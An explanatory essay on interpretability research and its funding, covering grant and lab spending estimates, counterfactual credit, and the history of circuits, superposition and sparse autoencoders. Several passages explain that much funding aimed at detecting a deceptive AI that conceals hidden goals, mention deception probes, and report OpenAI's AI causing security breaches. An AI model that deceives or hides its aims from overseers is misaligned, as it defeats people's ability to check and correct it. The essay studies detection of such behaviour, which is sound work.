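# Whether Philanthropy Mattered to Interpretability Research Once Companies and Venture Capital Funded It

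## Interpretability, its funders and what it means for money to matter

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Philanthropists, AI developers, venture capital investors and governments have all funded it. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Open Philanthropy, began giving in that area in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then companies were spending far more on interpretability than donors were, which raises the question of whether the donors' money changed anything that company money would not have changed anyway.

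### What researchers look for inside a model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no person chose. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the network's outputs are good enough. The weights then stay fixed. When a user types a question, the network converts the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses the weights to do arithmetic on the previous layer's numbers, and the intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each question.

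Anyone with a copy of the model can read both sets of numbers, but the numbers alone don't explain how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

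Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network performs. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared this to a programmer reconstructing human-readable source code from a binary file. (The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes the passage in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.) Older branches have other aims, such as explaining why a model made a particular decision.

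A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to something people can name. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which contributes one number to one layer. Researchers found neurons in image models that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. Language models proved harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that most of their neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can express more concepts than it has neurons if it mixes them together. Researchers have therefore looked for features in combinations of neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers still disagree about the right unit of study. In late 2026 the startup Goodfire published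 two posts arguing that single neurons are more interpretable than people had assumed.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. In an image model, the neuron that detects cars takes input from the neurons that detect wheels and responds when they are active in the lower part of the picture. In Amodei's example from a language model, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, which in combination with "capital" activates one for Austin.

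Researchers also use two tools that don't require a full account of the circuit. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as deception. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects activations from examples where the model was honest and examples where it was not, then fits the classifier to separate them. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), testing whether the model uses that information requires a causal experiment, in which researchers change a component and observe what happens to the behaviour.

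Steering is an intervention of that kind. A researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts, and a change that improves one behaviour may make the model less coherent elsewhere. Steering may also suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation.

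Much of the money came from people who worried that training might produce a deceptive AI, one that pursues goals nobody gave it and conceals them. Testers who read only the model's answers would struggle to notice, since it would give the answers they hoped for. Amodei compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A model's activations offer a second source of evidence, so Open Philanthropy's 2025 invitation to applicants, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, listed probes as one way to catch a model taking subtly harmful actions. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same document that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that use only outputs. So, at least until then, funders were paying more for the possibility of a useful tool than for one that already worked.

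### Who pays

Open Philanthropy drew most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* ranks it as by far the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Smaller funders include Schmidt Sciences; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances; and Manifund, a platform where individual "regrantors" decide how to grant donors' money. These funders support university groups, nonprofits and independent researchers, and none expects a financial return on a grant. All of them fund many things besides interpretability. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered 21 research areas, so its AI safety totals are a poor guide to its spending on interpretability.

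Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ interpretability researchers directly and supply their computing power. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams. Their motives are mixed. Amodei presents interpretability as a safety measure, and also writes that Anthropic will try to apply it commercially, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. A lab's researchers have white-box access to its own models, meaning permission to inspect weights or activations, which no grant can buy on the open market. Outsiders mostly study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

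Venture-backed startups arrived last. The best known, Goodfire, sells a platform for inspecting, editing and monitoring models. Its investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to the company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire repeatedly over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire turned down the acquisition offer, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It is now one of four outside organisations carrying out embedded assessments (evaluations done inside a lab with privileged access) at OpenAI, as OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

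Governments fund research through grants and their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a worldwide grant programme for research on making AI systems follow human intent. Interpretability is again only part of the subject.

These funders overlap a good deal, and a piece of research often has more than one. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, as has Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with Wendy Schmidt. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that plans large safety grants, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The nonprofit Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and several universities.

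Companies and universities helped build the field alongside donors. Chris Olah, one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme of mechanistic interpretability, did so at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, and university researchers were at work in the same years. The scale of the work grew between about 2021 and 2024. Anthropic made interpretability central to the company and applied it to language models, other labs expanded their teams, and by 2024 investors were prepared to back a company that did little else. "Once companies funded it" refers to that growth, and there is no clear date before which philanthropy was the only funder.

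### Four ways a grant can matter

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a piece of research, that difference can take four forms.

The strongest claim for philanthropy is that a result would not exist without philanthropic funding. This is also the hardest claim to establish, because it requires showing that nobody else would have found the result. It is more believable when few people could do the work and no company had a reason to want it.

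A grant may instead have made the result come earlier. Researchers often arrive at the same idea once the tools and earlier work it requires are available, and in a growing field with well-paid company teams, the result may not have taken much longer without the grant.

A company can keep a discovery to itself, or publish it without the code and model that others would need to use it. Amodei writes of wanting a "unique advantage" from commercial interpretability, which is a reason to withhold some work, though Anthropic has published a great deal. If grant-funded researchers release work that a company would have withheld, the grant has changed who can use the result, regardless of who discovered it first.

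Finally, philanthropic funding may have led researchers to questions that company teams leave alone. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for new ways of finding features, with a focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", and for shared benchmarks for comparing methods. When funded researchers take up a question that companies neglect, there may be no company result to compare with, so it makes little sense to ask how many months the grant saved. The debate is then about whether the question deserved the attention.

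A grant's estimated effect can depend heavily on whether it is credited with a method's existence or only with its earlier arrival. Suppose a foundation gives two researchers $500,000, and in January 2023 they publish a method for finding features that a company team, working on its own, would have published in July 2024. The grant's effect is 18 months of earlier use. If the method is worth 10 units of progress a month to the field and stays useful for ten years, its total value is 1,200 units, and the grant accounts for 180 of them. A foundation that takes credit for the whole method therefore overstates its effect almost sevenfold.

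This estimate depends heavily on how likely the company was to publish. If it had a 70% chance of publishing in July 2024, and otherwise nobody would have found the method within the ten years, the expected effect is 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 1,200 = 486 units. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the 30% chance that the company wouldn't have published, so people who disagree about philanthropy's record may be disagreeing about that probability. If a second foundation would have paid the same researchers three months later, the first one brought the method forward by only three months, and its effect falls to 30 units. The estimate also excludes what the two researchers would otherwise have done with their time.

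Gaining eighteen months may still be very valuable. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI systems, and argues that a lead of even one or two years could decide whether reliable tools exist when very powerful systems arrive. If Amodei is right, a month gained before those systems arrive is worth far more than a month gained afterward, and valuing every month at 10 units understates the value of the grant.

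### Testing a claim of credit

To tell these cases apart for a particular advance, it helps to know who paid for it, whether a company team independently reached the same result and how much later, and whether the company built on the funded work.

If a company published the same result within a few weeks without drawing on the funded work, the grant sped up the discovery very little, so it has to be justified by openness or the choice of question. If the company extended the funded work, the grant had some effect, but its size is harder to measure because nobody can observe when the company would have made the discovery on its own. If no company published the result, the grant may have been necessary, or companies may have rightly seen no use for the result. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, since a lab may hold a finding for months before releasing it, or never release it.

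Participants' own accounts deserve less weight, because most participants are raising money, recruiting or selling something. Coefficient Giving claims in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. In the same letter, it concedes in a footnote about a malaria vaccine whose late-stage trials it supported that the scientist who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student deserves much more of the credit than the later funding does. The claim about AI safety has no such footnote. Goodfire told readers in *Announcing Our $50M Series A* that its researchers "helped found the field" and pioneered sparse autoencoders. Amodei admits that the history in his essay reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and nonprofits and academics appear in it mainly as later arrivals. He does acknowledge that Anthropic found sparse autoencoders useful "in parallel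 with others".

Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training, is an example of how a funder's claim to credit can grow. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations, highlights the $143,000 that four people gave Timaeus through the platform in August 2023, and says the group later merged with Resolution, "earning a $160m grant". It also argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. But Resolution is a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* presents the $160 million as support for Irving's plans to scale up alignment research and does not mention Timaeus. In any case, a later grant is evidence of another funder's confidence, not of research results.

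Judging by the dates, Manifund's donors may have had a more modest effect. According to *When you donate can matter more than where*, SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in the autumn of 2023. If SFF would have made that grant regardless, Manifund's donors brought the project forward by a few months. If SFF noticed Timaeus only because the first grant had let it launch, the donors may have had a much larger effect.

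## Spending estimates: grants, lab budgets and venture capital

Nobody tracks total spending on interpretability. Donors publish many of their grants but rarely break down grants to whole organisations by topic. Frontier labs don't report interpretability budgets, and startups announce how much they have raised but not how much they have spent. Any total therefore rests partly on guesses, some of which affect it much more than others.

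### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's spending is the best documented. Eleven of its public grants, totaling $7.3 million, have interpretability as their stated purpose, and most appear on its own website. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give, lists one to Stanford University. Longterm Wiki, a website that checks its copies of grant records against Open Philanthropy's database, dates that grant to April 2025 in *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* (2026). Another grant, from January 2024, appears in Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2026).

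Several of the sums would each pay for about one researcher. According to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, $116,072 funded a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in David Bau's lab. According to its *Leap Labs interpretability research*, the company Leap Labs received $230,000, mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
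|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 over four years | Research by Nora Belrose and new hires | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University | $1,095,017 over two years | David Bau's research on large language models | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard University | $1,000,000 over two years | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's research on how models represent users and themselves | Longterm Wiki |
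| Stanford University | $743,500 | Christopher Potts's research | Good Ventures |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 over two years | Atticus Geiger's research, open course materials and mentoring | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University | $562,128 over two years | An earlier grant for Bau's research | Open Philanthropy |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Methods that work on any type of model | Open Philanthropy |
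| Northeastern University | $116,072 | Sam Marks's postdoctoral position | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | $100,000 | A more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the design behind leading language models | Open Philanthropy |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent research | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | $50,000 | Research with Alex Tamkin | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | **$7,345,990** | | |

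These grants are small when spread over the years they cover. The four largest with a stated length total $2.1 million a year. Assuming the six with no stated length lasted one year each, Open Philanthropy would have paid $3.7 million a year if all eleven had run at once.

Some other grants belong on the list if they are judged by the content of the work rather than its label. Open Philanthropy gave the startup Guide Labs $750,000 over 18 months for tools that diagnose a model's errors and will be free to use. Two grants to Timaeus came to $1,557,000. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* describes a June 2025 award of $499,597 to Emma Pierson, whose earlier work used sparse autoencoders to find what in a restaurant review predicts its star rating. Sparse autoencoders come from interpretability research, though that work used them to study the reviews rather than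 the network. Including all of these grants brings the total to $10.2 million.

A dataset of AI safety funding posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 gives a much lower figure for interpretability, $1.04 million from all funders combined. That is less than half of the EleutherAI grant alone, so the dataset must either omit that grant or count it under another heading. With only 79 grants, worth $764 million altogether, it will include the largest awards but miss most of the small ones, and nearly all the interpretability grants were small. It also puts each grant under at most one topic, so general support for an organisation that does some interpretability adds nothing to the interpretability total. The dataset's compiler calculated that attention to interpretability, measured in papers, was 37 times what its funding would predict. Using $7.3 million instead of $1.04 million reduces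 this to about five times.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorts grants mostly by their names, counts $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so, which also covered robustness, value alignment, forecasting and training programmes, is a rough ceiling on the funder's interpretability grants that year. The ceiling may be higher, because Open Philanthropy put its own 2024 spending on technical safety at about $50 million.

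### Counting part of the general grants

The biggest uncertainty is how much funding to count for organisations that did interpretability alongside other work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that later became better known for work on controlling untrusted models, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. If between a quarter and a half of that $25.4 million supported interpretability, the estimate rises by $6.4 million to $12.7 million. Adding even the low figure nearly doubles the total for labelled grants. Redwood also received $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange that financed the fund collapsed.

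MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, presents the same problem because it also trains people in alignment and governance. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025, though the record failed the site's own source check. Counting 10% to 30% of the grant as interpretability funding adds $2.4 million to $7.1 million. General support for Apollo Research, which evaluates models and has also published interpretability research, would need similar treatment.

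Counting part of the grants to Redwood and MATS raises Open Philanthropy's total to between $16 million and $30 million. The percentages used are assumptions, not figures from the organisations' accounts, and the money counted this way makes up more of the total than the grants labelled as interpretability. Coefficient Giving's later grant of $160 million for Resolution could add more than this entire total. If a tenth of it went to interpretability, it would add $16 million.

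### Other donors

A public list from the summer of 2026 gives the following estimates of philanthropic giving to AI safety as a whole:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
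| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AISTOF, a multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $10 million | no estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants | $3 million | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors | $0 | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $4 million |

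These figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 figures are rough estimates. For example, the Longview figure is twice the amount by which a running total on its website grew in the first half of the year.

Funders label very little of the money as interpretability funding. Open Philanthropy's labelled grants were $2.1 million to $3.7 million a year, or 0.5% to 1% of its $400 million. The other funders in the table gave about $154 million in 2025. If 1% to 5% of that went to interpretability, they contributed $1.5 million to $7.7 million. Adding a year's share of the MATS grant ($1.2 million to $3.5 million) brings total philanthropic funding for interpretability in 2025 to roughly $5 million to $15 million.

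The total for 2026 is probably higher. Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot interpretability programme focused on detecting and reducing deception in AI models. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years. Ten awards would cost between $3 million and $10 million, which could exceed the combined value of Open Philanthropy's labelled grants in the table.

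The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller funder, is closing. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 on average. The grants covered many subjects, but the fund often supported people and projects before anyone else did. A new fund will take over some of its role, with a seed grant of about $1 million.

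### What the labs spend

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't publish what they spend on interpretability, so outsiders have to estimate it by multiplying the number of people working on it by the cost per person. All the inputs here are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff at the three labs combined | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Pay and overheads per person | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
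| Computing per person | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Annual total** | **$32 million** | **$105 million** | **$360 million** |

The high estimate is more than eleven times the low one, and reasonable estimates could fall outside that range in either direction. Staff numbers depend on definitions, such as whether an engineer who maintains a deception probe on a commercial product counts as interpretability staff or as part of a monitoring team. Much of the pay at these companies is in shares, whose value may have multiplied since the employee received them. Computing is perhaps the least reliable input, because a lab can value an hour on its own chips at what the hour costs to provide, at the price a customer would pay, or at the value of what another research team could have done with it.

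Even if the estimate is poor, the three labs together spend more on interpretability than Open Philanthropy's labelled grants provide. Those grants come to $3.7 million a year, which would employ fewer than five people even at the low cost of $800,000 each, and the labs clearly have more than five interpretability researchers between them.

The comparison with philanthropy as a whole is less certain. For 2025, the middle estimate of lab spending is about ten times the midpoint for donors. The ratio falls to about two with the lowest lab estimate and the highest philanthropic one, and rises above seventy with the highest lab estimate and the lowest philanthropic one. The labs very likely spent far more than donors, but any particular multiple is uncertain.

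The gap is also much smaller in people than in dollars. Philanthropic money mostly pays university and nonprofit salaries. If a grant-funded researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $10 million supports 50 people, compared with 70 in the middle estimate for the labs. A ten-to-one difference in spending therefore doesn't imply that labs do ten times as much research, although the 50 would include students and trainees and would have much less computing power.

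### Startups

Goodfire has announced three funding rounds. The venture firm Lightspeed led the first, which raised $7 million in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in 2025 and that Anthropic also invested. In the announcement, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. The third round, in February 2026, raised $150 million, bringing the total to $207 million, about 28 times the value of Open Philanthropy's eleven labelled grants.

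But Goodfire had not spent most of that $207 million on research by early 2026. Even if it had spent all of its first $57 million in the 18 months before the third round, its total spending, including sales and office rent, would have been $38 million a year. If the other $150 million lasts two to four years, the company will spend $37.5 million to $75 million of it a year. If half of that goes to research, which is a guess, it will spend $19 million to $38 million a year on research. Goodfire has described plans for a platform, work with customers, new training methods and scientific discovery as well as basic research, but has not said how it would divide the money.

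Some of this spending also differs in purpose from the grants. Goodfire, for example, worked with the company Prima Mente and used interpretability to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. This work may be valuable, and its methods may carry over to language models, but a donor worried about deceptive AI wouldn't count all of the spending on it as safety research.

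Valuations are an even poorer measure of research budgets. Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February is an estimate of what the whole company is worth. Only the $150 million that investors paid reached the company, and it bought them 12% of the shares if the valuation includes the new money. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that money would have gone to shareholders and would not necessarily have increased the research budget. Part of the attraction was the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and later joined Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in him.

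Much less funding is publicly known for other interpretability startups. Guide Labs and Leap Labs each received grants from Open Philanthropy, so a company's interpretability work may have philanthropic funding too. The LessWrong dataset lists $268.5 million of venture capital for AI safety companies, but $218.5 million of it went to four security firms (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera). The remaining $50 million is one of Goodfire's three rounds, and the dataset omits the other two.

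Company money can also appear twice in a total. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire could be counted both as venture capital raised by Goodfire and as Anthropic's spending on interpretability. Goodfire does work inside OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI pays for it, adding OpenAI's spending to Goodfire's would count the same work twice.

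### Donors whose money comes from AI companies

According to the 2026 list, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so if it gives that much, an AI company's success will have created one of the largest philanthropic budgets in the field in a single year.

Older funders also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, joined by Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt back the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, respectively. Those three funders and the Center, now called Macroscopic Ventures, gave $475 million of the roughly $550 million in the 2025 column. Most of the money probably didn't come from Anthropic shares, since Moskovitz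 made a fortune at Facebook and Tallinn at Skype long before Anthropic existed. But the shares are worth far more now than in 2021, and future giving may depend on them more.

Whether philanthropy mattered depends more on who controlled the money than on where it came from. A university group with a grant from Tallinn's fund doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, and it can study a question that has no use in any product. The common origin of the money does make funding less secure, because a fall in the value of AI companies would cut lab budgets, startup fundraising and some donors' wealth at the same time. Philanthropy would therefore be a poor reserve when companies were cutting back.

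### Why the totals say little about impact

A spending total weights every dollar equally. Neel Nanda's $70,000 is less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's labelled grants, whether the research led nowhere or changed what everyone else worked on. The totals also include research that labs never share, which may make a lab's own models safer but doesn't help researchers elsewhere.

How much a grant adds depends on what others are spending on the same question. If labs already spend $50 million a year on a method, a $1 million grant for more work on it raises the total by 2%. The gain in knowledge may be smaller still if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the only other funding is $500,000 from a university, the same grant triples the total. Neither donors nor labs publish their spending by research question, so field-wide figures don't show which case applies to a given grant.

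## Who paid for the methods that find features and circuits

Papers are better evidence than budgets of who paid for a particular advance, because authors name their employers and often thank their funders. Company researchers have produced most of the best-known results in the main line of mechanistic interpretability since 2020. Researchers on grants produced several of the steps between those results, and in 2023 some of them and Anthropic published the same method within weeks of each other.

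### Circuits and superposition

By 2017 David Bau and other academics had matched single neurons to recognisable concepts. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits articles, which also studied the connections between neurons in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. For each neuron, the team looked for the pictures that activated it most, then examined the weights connecting it to neurons in the layer before. They found circuits in those weights, such as the one linking wheels to cars.

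OpenAI employed the team. In March 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million for general support. Donors may therefore have paid for a small part of the work, but nobody can trace a general grant to one team three years later.

At Anthropic, Olah's next team turned to language models. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out what very small models with only attention heads compute. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current one. In 2022 the team described induction heads. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head finds the word that followed "Ada" last time and makes "Lovelace" more likely.

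Full language models also contain MLP layers, and many of the neurons in these layers respond to unrelated things. In September 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a possible explanation, called superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to represent cars, cats and boats. There are too few neurons for each concept to have its own, but each can have its own combination of activations: (1, 0) for a car, (−0.6, 0.8) for a cat and (−0.6, −0.8) for a boat. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, which makes it hard to interpret alone. The combinations interfere when several concepts appear together, so the arrangement works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

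Anthropic paid for all of this research, partly with money from investors who were also donors. The idea of superposition also had academic roots. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used related mathematics to separate the meanings of ambiguous words in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

### Locating and editing facts

In February 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and other university researchers released a different kind of method, one for finding where a language model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and put the saved activations back one at a time. Restoring the activations of certain MLP layers in the middle of the network brought the answer back, and a small change to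 the weights of one such layer could make the model name a different city.

Open Philanthropy first supported Bau's Northeastern research on language models in November 2022, about nine months later, so that grant can't have started the work. Other donors may have contributed, but the dates don't show whether they did. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft had already released a paper on a similar idea in April 2021, which linked facts to particular "knowledge neurons" and changed the model's answers by altering them.

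### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, researchers need a way to recover combinations like the three above from activations alone, without knowing in advance what the concepts are or how many there are. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version:

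c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Multiplying M by x measures how far the activations point in each direction. The numbers in b shift those measurements up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so c lists how active each feature is. The second equation adds the active features together to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. M usually has more rows than x has numbers, so there can be more features than neurons.

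Training adjusts M and b over millions of examples to reduce the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is α, a number the researchers choose, times the sum of the feature activations. A larger α increases the penalty for using many features at once.

In this example, the rows of M are the car, cat and boat directions, b is zero, α is 0.1 and x is (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying x by M gives −1.2 for car, 2 for cat and −0.56 for boat. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving c = (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction is 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which equals x exactly, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An autoencoder with one feature for each neuron could also reconstruct x perfectly, but its activations would be 1.2 and 1.6, for a loss of 0.28. The loss is therefore lower when the autoencoder uses the network's own direction for cats.

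If a car and a cat appear together, each with strength 1, x is (0.4, 0.8), and the same autoencoder gives each a strength of only 0.4 because their directions partly cancel. The method therefore depends on such features rarely appearing together.

Real features don't always fit a simple description. Cunningham's group had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description when the feature would be active. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that autoencoders did about as well by such measures on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

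### Three groups in ten months

This method is the best test of philanthropy's influence, because a startup, a group of mostly grant-funded researchers and a frontier lab all worked on it at nearly the same time.

Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety startup in London, came first. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022 as part of their work there. They generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen, to check whether an autoencoder could recover those directions. It did so over a fairly wide range of values for the sparsity penalty α, which slightly surprised them. Their results from a small language model looked different enough that they wanted further experiments. They published early so that others could continue, and said in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* that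 they had had little time for the project since. All three had left Conjecture by the time others repeated the experiment.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary. They posted further results on language models during 2023 and published the full paper in September with three co-authors, including Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, who was by then at Apollo Research. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported Huben. Cunningham had help from the MATS training programme, with funding from the nonprofit AI Safety Support. Companies also contributed, with CoreWeave providing computing through EleutherAI and OpenAI giving the group free use of its models.

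The $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI for interpretability shouldn't count towards the cost of this paper, because EleutherAI was already presenting the autoencoder research as part of its own work when the two organisations discussed the grant.

Anthropic published its version, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on 4 October. All 24 authors worked there. They studied a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but they trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's group used, and extracted up to 131,072 features. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the features were not just accidents of one training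 run.

### Who influenced whom

The three projects were connected. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were responding to Anthropic's research on superposition, and they thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for his comments. Bricken then repeated their experiment at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues write in their paper that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". Dictionary learning is the general name for finding a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce data. Bricken and colleagues also describe Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation and thank four of its five authors for feedback.

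Anthropic might well have reached sparse autoencoders without any of them. It had already named dictionary learning as a possible answer to superposition, and it was ruling out the main alternative, training models whose neurons were rarely active and so wouldn't need to represent several concepts each. Bricken and colleagues use an example to explain why this failed. They consider one neuron and four equally common inputs, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds to only one input, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words for the other inputs, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it responds to two inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even without superposition.

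With that option gone, Anthropic tried several standard dictionary-learning methods before settling on autoencoders, partly because autoencoders could handle very large datasets. Conjecture's report may have affected which method Anthropic chose and when. If so, the most important outside influence came from a startup, and its investors deserve more of the credit than any donor.

The grants behind Cunningham's paper had a smaller effect. It and Anthropic's paper appeared less than five weeks apart, so the grants clearly weren't necessary for the method to exist. They may have saved more than five weeks, though, because Anthropic's researchers had been reading the Cunningham group's interim results, which could have encouraged them to put more effort into autoencoders. A few weeks to a few months seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved.

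The grants also made the work more open. Anyone could download Cunningham's code and the models it was used on, which had several layers. In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues took Cunningham's results as a sign that the method would work on somewhat larger models than their own. But open code would have arrived soon without the grants. Neel Nanda, who didn't work at Anthropic, reproduced the main result of Anthropic's paper and released two trained autoencoders, and his summary appeared alongside the paper.

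Even a few weeks may have been good value, because the whole project probably cost less than employing one researcher at a frontier lab for a year. Each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

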